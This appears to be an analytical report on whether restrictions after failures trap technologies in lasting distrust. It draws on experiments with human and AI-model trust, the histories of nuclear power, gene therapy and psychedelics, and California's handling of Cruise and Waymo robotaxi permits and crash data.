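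| Experiment | How long it continued after a failure | What people could see if they stopped relying on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) | One choice | The model's later predictions, but not the right answers |
| Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), last experiment | One choice, then ten predictions | Nothing the model predicted |
| Pareek and colleagues | One phase of renewed accuracy | Every label, though they could judge only the familiar ones |
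| Gill and colleagues | Up to 50 rounds | The advice, and what would have happened if they had taken it |
| Martell and colleagues | 17 answers | Every answer |
| Jones and colleagues, with feedback | Up to four conversations | The adviser's arguments and the right answer |

The 2018 experiment was the only one in which people who abandoned the model could no longer observe it, and they had no later chance to change their minds. So none of the six experiments could have shown a trap caused by missing evidence.

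Gill and colleagues found distrust that persisted even when people had complete evidence. In each round of rock, paper, scissors, participants chose a move, saw an algorithm's advice, and either kept their move or switched. They then learned how the round would have gone under either choice. People who rejected the advice in one round tended to reject it again in the next, whatever the result, while the reactions of people who accepted it depended on the result.

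This could be a self-sustaining habit, or some people may dislike advice from the start and reject it every time. In either case, more evidence might not be enough to restore use of a restricted system, because the people who receive the evidence also have to act on it.

### AI models that check one another

Overseers are sometimes AI models themselves. *Trust Between AI Agents*, a June 2026 study by Yujiao Chen of MIT, measured how much six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google checked a teammate's work. Four agents had to assemble a four-part password to escape a room. Each could solve one part, and for the other parts it could see only which agents had endorsed an answer. An agent could pay one coin to check a part for itself. The game eliminated any agent that submitted a wrong password, or one at random if nobody submitted a password. Three of the agents ran on the model under test,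 and the fourth followed a script that determined when it would be wrong.

Some models check more than others whatever their teammates do, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games, and counted any drop in checking below that version's level as trust. With a teammate that was always right, four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 to 0.4. Of the two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini reduced its checking slightly and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly at all.

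Trust generally recovered more slowly after a failure than it had first grown. When the scripted teammate made one mistake in the first game and none in the next ten, Opus averaged 2.1 checks in those ten games and GPT-5.1 averaged 1.2, well above their levels with a faultless teammate. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as if it had no memory of the teammate's good games. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception, making 2.2 checks per game with or without the early mistake.

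The timing of failures also affected the models' behaviour. When two failures came in consecutive games, Sonnet aimed 57 percent of its later checks at the agent that had failed. When three good games separated the failures, that share was 24 percent, about the same as after a single failure. For Opus, the figures were 53 and 37 percent. The total number of checks was almost the same either way, so clustering affected which agents these two models checked more than how often they checked.

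No people took part, so the results are evidence only about models acting as overseers. The models carried a written summary from one game to the next, and Chen suggests that two adjacent failures may become a simple story of unreliability in such a summary. A different form of memory or a newer model might produce a different result. Each condition had only five or ten runs of the game.

The game also differs from a trust trap in that a distrustful agent checks its teammate more. The teammate stays on the team, and each check produces evidence that could clear it. Extra checking has a drawback, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash made almost six checks per game even with a faultless teammate, and in the games with failures, 99 percent of its eliminations happened because nobody submitted a password.

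### Why slow recovery is not enough

None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether trust was slowly recovering in full or settling at a lower steady state. Suppose an incident cuts people's trust in a system from 80 points to 40. In one group, each successful task closes 5 percent of the remaining gap to 80. In another, each closes 15 percent of the remaining gap to a lower level of 65. After 17 tasks, as many as Martell and colleagues observed after the error in their experiment, both groups are at about 63, and they have never been more than about 5 points apart. It would be hard to tell the groups apart in a small study that stopped there. After another 60 tasks, the first group is at 79 and the second is at 65.

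Even the second group would not necessarily be in a trap, because its members might have correctly learned that the system was worse than they had thought.

Researchers could apply some of the tests from the poverty studies in a laboratory. They could give two randomly chosen groups the same reliable system, but arrange for one group to see several early failures. Participants would decide how many tasks to hand over and would see results only for those tasks. If the groups settled on handing over different numbers of tasks, the researchers could require some members of the warier group to use the system for a short or a long period, again chosen at random, and then let them decide for themselves. If the trap has a threshold, the short period should have only a passing effect and the long one a lasting effect.

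The experiment would still cover only part of a trust trap in a company. It could show whether individuals get stuck for lack of evidence, but a session of about an hour is too short for people to forget how to review the system's work, for engineers to leave, or for the developer to replace the model. Those changes take months, so evidence about them has to come from organisations that restricted a technology and later tried to bring it back.

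## Nuclear power, gene therapy and psychedelic research after restriction

Nuclear power, gene therapy and psychedelic drugs in the United States are well-documented examples of technologies restricted for decades, long enough for specialists to retire and old evidence to go out of date. The useful questions about each are what the authorities restricted, what evidence still reached them, whether their oversight got better or worse, and what ended the restriction.

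### New reactors after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread what was happening, and part of the core of the Unit 2 reactor melted. Little radiation escaped, but the reactor never ran again. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, issued no new operating licences for about a year, then ordered changes to control rooms, training and emergency plans at every plant, but did not ban new reactors.

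Unit 1, the undamaged reactor next door, faced a tougher restriction. It stayed shut for more than six years, partly because the NRC held long hearings on whether its owner was fit to run it. Physics Today reports that it restarted in 1985 and supplied power to more than 800,000 homes for decades. It closed in 2019, 15 years before its licence ran out, at a time when cheap natural gas was making it hard for many American reactors to compete.

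US reactor orders collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, then none for thirty years. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40 percent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Many people still date the industry's decline from the accident. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause of US nuclear power's woes?*, a post on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, quotes a 2006 magazine article that calls this the received wisdom.

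One cause was weak demand. Until the 1973 oil crisis, American electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year, enough to double it every decade, and utilities ordered reactors to match. Growth then fell by more than half, and many of the reactors on order were no longer needed.

High interest rates also made delays more expensive. Suppose a utility borrows $2 billion to build a reactor and spends it in equal yearly instalments. At 8 percent interest, it owes about $2.4 billion when the reactor opens if construction takes six years and $3.2 billion if it takes twelve. At 14 percent, it owes $2.8 billion after six years and $4.5 billion after twelve. The six-year delay therefore costs $0.7 billion at 8 percent and $1.7 billion at 14 percent. When new safety rules slowed construction in the early 1980s, interest rates were among the highest in American history, so nobody can neatly separate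 the damage done by regulation from the damage done by interest rates.

Reactors that opened in the early 1970s typically took five to seven years to build, while those that opened in the late 1980s often took more than ten. In the extreme case, Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee went into service in 2016, 43 years after construction began, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*.

Costs rose too. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined 107 American plants and found that "soft" factors outside the reactor hardware contributed more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which encloses the reactor, more than doubled, mainly because workers on site got less done per hour. Regulation may still have been a cause, because a crew that stands idle while engineers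 redesign a pipe support gets less done whether the redesign was due to a new safety rule or to bad planning.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024) take the opposite view in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*. They argue that the accident halted the growth of the reactor fleet and stifled innovation in nuclear physics, and that accumulated scientific knowledge determines how much power reactors can produce. This would be the kind of feedback loop a trap needs. They estimate that the loss of these reactors caused 2.3 million premature deaths, among other harms. But any such estimate depends on how many reactors utilities would have built without the accident, and the early cancellations suggest that the old goal of 1,000 plants by 2000 is a poor guide to that number.

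### Better oversight of the reactors already running

Orders for new reactors stayed at zero, but the number in operation rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990 because utilities finished many reactors already under construction. This gave regulators and engineers more operating experience to learn from every year.

The industry also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to use that experience. INPO sends teams of experienced staff to inspect plants and share lessons between them. The companies had a reason to support it because they shared a reputation. INPO's organisers briefed the NRC on its staffing and progress soon after its founding.

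A presentation hosted by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes how INPO influences companies. INPO's reports are confidential, but it can take a complaint to a company's board, its ratings affect the company's insurance, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown or a change of executives. The presentation also compares a typical plant in the 1980s with one about thirty years after INPO's founding.

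| Measure | 1980s | About 30 years after INPO's founding |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its maximum output that the plant produced | 63% | 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per year | 7 | 0 |

At the later rate, 100 reactors produce as much electricity as 144 did at the earlier rate, so the existing fleet became much more useful under tighter supervision.

INPO may not deserve all the credit. NRC enforcement also became stricter after the accident, though The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how a Republican Congress targeted that enforcement in the 1990s. Economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that electricity market deregulation and ownership consolidation were associated with a 10 percent increase in reactors' operating performance. Owners also closed some of their worst plants, which raised the average of the remaining fleet.

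These figures also measure how well the plants ran, which is not quite the same as how well they were overseen. The fall in shutdowns is the closer measure of oversight, because some automatic shutdowns are false alarms. But a plant can run smoothly while its overseers miss a serious hazard. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had developed over several years of inspections. Oversight of running plants very probably improved after 1979, but nobody has directly counted the hazards that inspectors missed.

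The ability to build reactors seems to have declined over the same period. In 2012 the NRC approved two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first it had cleared for construction since 1978. They opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that productivity at recent American plants was as low as one-thirteenth of what was expected.

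The American record does not show that building reactors regularly keeps their costs down. Even when utilities were building many reactors, later plants based on an existing design cost more than the first, which MIT News describes as contrary to expectations. The record therefore doesn't support calling this a trap in which a lack of practice makes reactors expensive and the expense prevents practice, because such a trap also needs a second state in which regular building keeps costs down. A trust trap would further require that overseers' doubts kept utilities from building, but for most of the period after 1979, utilities weren't asking for permission.

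### Licensing reform up to 2026

Applicants are now seeking reactor licenses, and the government wants to decide on them faster. Executive Order 14300, from May 2025, directed the NRC to speed up the licensing of safe nuclear technologies. Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) describes a 553-page proposal that may be the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports a proposed overhaul of the rules for both licensing and overseeing reactors.

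In October 2026, the NRC finalised a narrower rule that deals directly with missing evidence. Companies that want to build a new type of commercial reactor often have no operating record for it. They can now support an application with test data from demonstration reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorised. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), the applicant must still meet all NRC requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

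A demonstration reactor can serve as a bridge investment because it yields evidence at a smaller scale than commercial use. How much of that evidence applies to a commercial plant depends on how the two differ. It is too early to know whether the rule will lead to more reactors or safer decisions. Faster licensing alone would not show that the old standards were too strict, since the executive order was meant to speed up licensing.

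### Gene therapy after two kinds of failure

In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him an experimental gene therapy. He had a rare disorder in which ammonia builds up in the blood, but his case was mild enough to control with diet and drugs. The researchers used an adenovirus, a type of cold virus, which they had modified to carry a working gene to his liver. The virus set off a massive immune reaction.

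In January 2000 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspended all gene therapy trials at the university's institute. Its inspectors found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients, and had treated Gelsinger even though his ammonia level was above the trial's limit.

Oversight had been poor across the country. After the death, the National Institutes of Health asked researchers who had used adenoviruses to review their records. They disclosed 691 serious adverse events, of which they had promptly reported only 39, or about 6 percent. The patients' illnesses probably caused many of these events, but the regulators could not have judged that without the reports. The two agencies responded with stricter monitoring plans and regular safety meetings, so oversight improved during the restriction.

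Laboratory work also continued, so the restriction stopped the dangerous activity at the institute without stopping research into alternatives. James Wilson, who had led the institute, stopped running human trials, but his laboratory went on to find new carriers in a different and generally milder family, the adeno-associated viruses. It reported AAV8 in 2002 and AAV9 in 2004. AAV9 later became the carrier in Zolgensma, a treatment for infants with spinal muscular atrophy, which the FDA approved in 2019.

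A different danger appeared in Europe, where teams in Paris and London used a retrovirus to treat 20 boys born with almost no working immune system. Most of the boys gained a working one, but five developed leukaemia, and one of those five died. A retrovirus inserts its genes into the patient's DNA. In most of the leukaemia cases, it had inserted them near *LMO2*, a gene that can drive cancer, and genetic switches in the virus had turned *LMO2* on.

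In January 2003, after the second leukaemia case, the FDA suspended about 30 American trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells. Within months it let trials resume case by case, for instance where patients had no good alternative. The boys already treated remained under observation. Since most of the leukaemias appeared two and a half to six years after treatment, researchers could gather much of the important evidence while enrolment was paused.

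Researchers then removed the switches from the virus. In 2014, Salima Hacein-Bey-Abina and colleagues reported on nine boys who had received the new version. One had died of an infection he already had, and none of the other eight had leukaemia after one to three years. That result alone was weak evidence of safety, because even if the risk had still been one in four, as with the old virus, there was a 10 percent chance that none of the eight would develop leukaemia even with long follow-up. But the researchers didn't have to wait to see whether dozens of children fell ill. They could also examine where the virus had inserted itself, and they found fewer insertions near *LMO2* and other cancer genes.

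The first approvals came slowly. China approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003, and the European Union approved its first gene therapy in 2012. The United States approved its first for an inherited disease, a treatment for a form of blindness, in December 2017, 18 years after Gelsinger's death. Investors had lost interest in the field in the early 2000s, and it would probably have recovered faster with more money.

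This was still not a trap, because the adenovirus given to Gelsinger and the original retrovirus were too dangerous for those uses and the restrictions on them were justified. The field recovered with different products. Animal studies, small trials in very ill patients and results from other countries helped it move from halted trials to approved drugs.

### The gene therapy deaths of 2025

Recent holds have been much shorter. In the spring of 2025, the company Sarepta reported that two boys who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, its gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that destroys the muscles. In July it emerged that a man in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy had also died of liver failure. The FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The company refused at first but agreed a few days later.

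Ten days after making the request, the FDA let shipments resume for patients who could still walk. In November it added its strongest type of warning to the label and limited the treatment to that group. Sarepta planned a trial to test whether adding a drug that suppresses the immune system would make the treatment safe enough for patients who can't walk. The trial could therefore provide evidence for lifting the restriction on these patients.

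Two other holds ended within about three months. Rocket Pharmaceuticals had to stop a trial in May 2025 after the death of a patient with Danon disease, which damages the heart. The FDA lifted the hold in August, after the company lowered the dose and dropped a drug it had recently added to the preparation for treatment. Intellia, which edits genes inside the body, faced a hold on two trials in October after a patient had severe liver damage. The patient died in November, and the FDA let one of the trials resume in January 2026.

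In all three cases, the overseers could restrict some patient groups, doses or trials while allowing others. Better tests and twenty years of experience with these viruses presumably helped. However, these were prominent products whose makers had strong reasons to fight for them. A small company that runs out of money during a hold may drop a treatment that could have been safe.

### Psychedelics and evidence the law made harder to get

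The restriction on psychedelics followed a build-up of concern rather than a single incident. Many medical studies in the 1950s and 1960s examined LSD and psilocybin, the active ingredient of "magic mushrooms". As recreational use spread, political alarm and reports of bad reactions grew. In 1970 Congress put both drugs in Schedule I of the Controlled Substances Act, the strictest category.

A Schedule I drug has a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use and no accepted safety under medical supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* explains that nobody may make, dispense or possess such a drug except in federally approved research. Even then, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) limits how much manufacturers may produce each year.

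The law left "accepted medical use" undefined. From 1992 the DEA applied a test with five conditions:

- the drug's chemistry is known and reproducible
- there are adequate safety studies
- there are adequate, well-controlled studies that prove it works
- qualified experts accept it
- the scientific evidence is widely available

Most of these conditions depend on research, which the drug's legal status makes slower and more expensive. According to a Government Accountability Office (GAO) paper covered by Marijuana Moment, researchers need the DEA's permission and a supply of clinical-grade drugs. Universities also have to pay for secure storage and extra paperwork. Schedule I status could therefore help keep a drug in Schedule I by making it harder to gather the evidence needed to move it. In *States Should Start Planning Now For FDA Approval Of Psychedelics* (2026), Angell reports that a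 federal health agency has acknowledged that this status hampered research for decades.

Schedule I was only one of the reasons psychedelic research stopped. In *The Trials of Psychedelic Therapy* (2018), the historian Matthew Oram emphasises a 1962 law that required companies to prove in controlled trials that their drugs worked. Psychedelic therapy was hard to test this way because patients can usually tell whether they have received the drug, and its effects depend on the therapist and the setting. The main manufacturer of LSD stopped supplying it in 1965, five years before Schedule I was created. The older studies also lost much of their value as research standards rose.

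American research that gave psychedelics to people had almost ended by the late 1970s. After about two years of seeking permission, the psychiatrist Rick Strassman restarted it in 1990 by giving DMT, a short-acting psychedelic, to volunteers at the University of New Mexico. In 2006 a team at Johns Hopkins University published an influential study of psilocybin in 36 healthy volunteers. Small trials in people with cancer and depression followed, funded largely by private donors. The drugs remained in Schedule I throughout this period.

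### Approval and rescheduling in 2026

No classic psychedelic has yet won FDA approval, but two applications may be close to a decision. On 9 November 2026, Compass Pathways completed its application for a psilocybin treatment for depression that has not responded to other drugs. In *NDA Submission Complete* (2026), Kuntz reports that in one late-stage trial, 39 percent of people who received two full doses had a reduction of at least 25 percent in their depression scores by the sixth week. In another trial, 25 percent of people had a reduction of that size after a single dose. Because the trials were separate, the second dose may not explain the whole difference. The average effect was modest. In the single-dose trial, scores on a 60-point scale fell by 3.6 points more with psilocybin than with a placebo.

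The other applicant is the Usona Institute, a nonprofit that began its late-stage trial in March 2024 (Parrish, *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?*, 2026). Psychedelic Alpha reported on 2 November that Usona had completed an application for psilocybin in major depression (*Usona Files Psilocybin for Depression NDA as Race With Compass Tightens*, 2026), but neither Usona nor the FDA has confirmed this.

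The FDA had promised both programmes a review in one or two months, instead of the standard 10 to 12, but it has reportedly shelved the voucher scheme, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026). Even after approval, the DEA and individual states would have to reschedule the drug before it became available.

For a drug with FDA approval, that last step is usually quick. Federal law gives the DEA 90 days, and in 2018 the agency moved Epidiolex, an epilepsy drug made from cannabis, out of Schedule I within about three months of approval. In April 2026, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to review any Schedule I product for a serious mental disorder once it has completed late-stage trials (*Accelerating Medical Treatments for Serious Mental Illness*, White House, 2026). *Fast-Tracked to the Medicine Cabinet* (2026),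 an analysis by the law firm Orrick, notes that the review could therefore begin before the FDA has decided on approval.

Other parts of the loop remain. A 2025 law was meant to make research on Schedule I drugs easier, and the government had until 16 January 2026 to issue the detailed rules. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Cohen, a Democratic congressman, complains that the DEA missed the deadline and that scientists are still waiting. In September the DEA moved to put several more psychedelics in Schedule I. In *DEA Schedule I Proposal Would Criminalize Compound with Breakthrough Therapy Status*, Students for Sensible Drug Policy (2026) objected that the FDA had already singled out one of them as a promising treatment for postpartum depression. The group campaigns against such bans, but the conflict it describes between the two agencies is real.

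Better evidence doesn't always favour approval. A therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder that uses MDMA (ecstasy) completed two late-stage trials, but an independent panel of FDA advisers voted against it. In August 2024 the FDA declined to approve it and asked for another trial (Drug Topics, 2026). Among other problems, most participants could guess whether they had received the drug. MDMA may yet prove safe and effective, but weaknesses in the trial evidence now explain why it remains restricted.

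For marijuana, by contrast, the authorities lowered the bar as well as weighing the evidence. In 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted an easier test of accepted medical use, based on widespread treatment by doctors under state programmes and some credible scientific support. The Justice Department ruled in 2024 that passing this test was enough to establish accepted medical use, according to a GAO report cited in Bureaucracy Times' *A Public Hearing Got Stayed for a Year* (2026). In April 2026 the government moved FDA-approved marijuana products and marijuana under state medical licences to Schedule III. Lowering the bar can free a technology from a trust trap, but it can also lift restrictions that should have stayed in place.

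### Which record looks most like a trap

The nuclear record needs two rows because the restrictions on running and new reactors had such different results.

| Record | What the authorities restricted | Evidence that still arrived | Oversight quality | What ended or eased the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running reactors | Operation under stricter rules | Plentiful, from a growing fleet | Probably improved | Rules stayed, while output rose |
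| New reactors | Licences for about a year, then tougher requirements | Little, once utilities finished their existing projects | Probably lost practice in judging construction | Renewed demand and licensing reform, still under way |
| Gene therapy | Particular trials and viruses | Laboratory work, small trials and follow-up of earlier patients | Improved | Safer viruses and doses |
| Psychedelics | Nearly all use outside approved research | Very little until the 1990s | Little practice for about 15 years, then gradual improvement | Not ended, though privately funded trials have led to applications |

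Of the three cases, psychedelic research best fits the pattern of a trust trap. The rule required evidence but also made it harder to collect, and a trust trap needs this mechanism. The restriction lasted more than fifty years, and researchers produced hardly any new evidence during roughly the first twenty.

Even so, the record doesn't establish that there was a trap. Researchers made progress in small steps without any change in the law, and each study helped to justify the next. If there was a threshold, nobody has located it. Private donors may have supplied enough outside evidence to break a real trap, or they may only have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway, and we don't know what would have happened without them. Wider medical use in, say, 1985 may also not have been as safe, because therapists had little tested guidance on whom to exclude and how to supervise patients.

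Gene therapy is the clearest case of slow recovery. New nuclear construction is harder to classify, because weak demand, high interest rates and rising costs would have kept orders low even if everyone had trusted the regulator. The reactors already running are the best evidence that tight restrictions need not weaken oversight, because they kept operating and their overseers kept learning.

These three histories can't show how common traps are. They are well known partly because the restrictions lasted a long time or ended dramatically. Suppose 5 percent of restrictions turn into traps, and historians are ten times as likely to write about a trap as about a restriction that ended routinely. Traps would then make up about a third of the histories. There may also be a bias in the opposite direction. A technology that remains trapped never produces the evidence that would show it was safe,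 so historians may count it as a failure.

Each field's history also combines many decisions. Gene therapy alone went through dozens of separate holds, and looking only at the overall pattern could miss a few safe treatments that never returned. To estimate how often trust traps occur, researchers would need a complete list of restrictions, such as every hold the FDA placed on gene therapy trials in one decade. They would then have to find out what happened to each treatment, including those that companies abandoned. The FDA does not routinely publish its holds, so researchers would need the agency's help to compile the list.

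## Robotaxi permits after serious crashes

Driverless taxis provide the longest public record of AI systems gaining and losing permission to operate. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may run cars without a driver, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to sell driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. General Motors (GM) controlled Cruise, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns Waymo. Cruise's service has since closed, while Waymo operates in more than a dozen American cities.

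### Cruise's crash and what it disclosed

The DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet that summer after a collision between one of the company's cars and a fire truck, according to InsideEVs.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

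The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds. The DMV had decided that the cars were not safe for the public, because they might not respond properly after hitting a pedestrian, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the order, the video that officials saw on 3 October ended at the car's first stop, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had then moved again. The DMV learned this from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October.

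Cruise's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, gave a somewhat different account after interviewing 88 employees and contractors and reviewing more than 200,000 documents. In a summary, Cruise said the evidence did not establish that its staff had meant to mislead regulators at the 3 October briefings. They had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but transmission problems kept some officials from seeing it. However, Fortune (2024) reports that they never described the dragging aloud, preferring to let the "video speak for itself". In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to 6abc's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024).

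The omission did lasting damage to oversight. When a regulator discovers that a company left out a fact, it has reason to doubt the company's other reports, so the company needs more evidence than before to prove the same thing.

### The attempted return

Two days after the suspension, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and in December 2023 it laid off about a quarter of its staff. The layoffs left some people unavailable for Quinn Emanuel's interviews, although the firm did not consider those interviews essential (Stanford CIS, 2024).

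In the spring of 2024 Cruise began driving again in Phoenix with people behind the wheel. It later added Dallas and Houston, and that autumn it planned to test up to five supervised cars in the Bay Area. Mathews (2024) writes that for more than a year GM executives kept promising that the robotaxis would soon be back.

On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi development. It had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016 (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise’s robotaxi development*). GM blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. It expected the decision to save more than $1 billion a year (Panday, 2024, *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*).

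### Waymo under the same regulators

Waymo kept its permits and continued to grow after Cruise's crash. In February 2024, CPUC staff put Waymo's application to expand into Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula on hold for further review, then approved it on 1 March. A much larger expansion took longer. The CPUC approved it in August 2026, the year after the DMV approved the same areas (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). The areas include Sacramento and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border.

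Waymo has also had safety problems. In May 2024 federal investigators began examining its cars' collisions with objects such as gates and chains, and closed the case in July 2025 after two recalls. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software again because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. These recalls were software updates, and the cars stayed in service.

Waymo's freeway driving led to a stricter response. In May 2026 its cars drove into closed construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides. It reported more than a dozen such cases in a June recall and resumed the rides later in the year. On 5 November three of its cars entered another closed work zone, on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, one of its cars tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

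The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the agency cited the repeated incursions and will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but has set no timeline.

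Waymo then stopped freeway rides in other states too. Before the pause, it offered freeway rides in five of its service areas. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, puts the total number of service areas at 13, while Potter puts it at 15. Rides on ordinary streets continued.

This sequence looks more like recurring incidents than a trust trap. Waymo resumed freeway service within months, and then the same kind of failure happened again on Highway 101. Nobody was hurt, but the fix made that summer had not been enough.

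### How Waymo's crashes compare with human drivers'

The latest comparison comes from Waymo itself and covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. The company counted crashes regardless of fault and compared them with local police data, adjusted for where its cars drive. It shows 95 percent confidence intervals as error bars. The counts below are calculated from the differences it published, and the intervals are approximate because they leave out uncertainty in the human benchmark.

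| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark. For example, Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported. Without that adjustment, the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

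An independent study reached a similar conclusion with less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, than human drivers. Because there were only 64 driverless crashes, the 68 percent figure has an uncertainty range of roughly 59 to 75 percent from chance alone. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small.

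Insurance claims also suggest that robotaxis are safer than human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles that found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re carried out that study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

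One criticism is that many robotaxis are empty when they crash, so fewer people can be hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found injuries in 28 percent of the driverless crashes studied, compared with 66 percent of crashes involving human drivers. When the driverless cars carried passengers, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as crashes that caused injuries.

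Deaths are too rare to compare separately. At the national rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars drove. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, so it cannot show whether its cars are safe in the places where the DMV has restricted them.

### Did Cruise's crash restrict its rivals?

Cruise may have damaged the industry's shared reputation, but regulators for the most part did not treat other firms as equally dangerous. San Francisco's city attorney sought wider restrictions. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), he renewed his call for the CPUC to reverse its approval of unlimited expansion. But the DMV suspended only Cruise, and the hold on Waymo's next expansion lasted only weeks.

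Restrictions spread from one place to others. Cruise stopped driverless service in states that had not ordered it to, and Waymo did the same with freeway rides three years later. This is sensible if every car runs the same software, since a fault in cars in California is probably also present in cars in Texas.

Restricting one firm also gives its rivals time to pull ahead. While Cruise was driving with people behind the wheel, Waymo was gaining passengers and collecting evidence. So the profit Cruise could expect from returning probably shrank during the suspension, which fits GM's complaint about competition.

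### What evidence could a suspended company collect?

Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). It could also test in other states, so the suspension did not stop it from gathering evidence.

Supervised driving would have taken a long time to show much about crashes, though. If each of the five supervised cars Cruise planned for the Bay Area had driven 100 miles a day, together they would have covered 182,500 miles in a year. Human drivers would have about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, based on Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco, so a system only as safe as human drivers would have a 30 percent chance of having none. In early 2026, Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, which meant they covered the same distance in less than eight hours.

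Ordinary supervised driving also would not have tested the failure that caused the suspension, because a safety driver should stop a car from moving with someone underneath it. Cruise needed simulations and closed-course tests to test for that failure, and no amount of driving could show that the company would be candid after another crash. The DMV required Cruise to show that it had corrected the deficiencies, but the order did not specify a test, mileage or deadline.

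Waymo is better placed because it can still collect evidence from driverless rides on ordinary streets. It is less clear how much it can learn on California freeways. KQED reports that the order covers testing as well as rides, while Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The order may apply only to driverless testing, or Waymo may be running the supervised tests in other states.

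### Did regulators get better at judging safety?

Regulators are better equipped than in 2023, but the improvement is uneven. From July 2026, a 2024 California law lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The DMV has also been more targeted, removing only freeways from Waymo's permit in 2026 after suspending all of Cruise's driverless operations in 2023. That difference may have more to do with the cases than with any change at the DMV, since nobody has accused Waymo of hiding anything about the freeway incidents. It is also unclear whether the DMV has gained expert staff.

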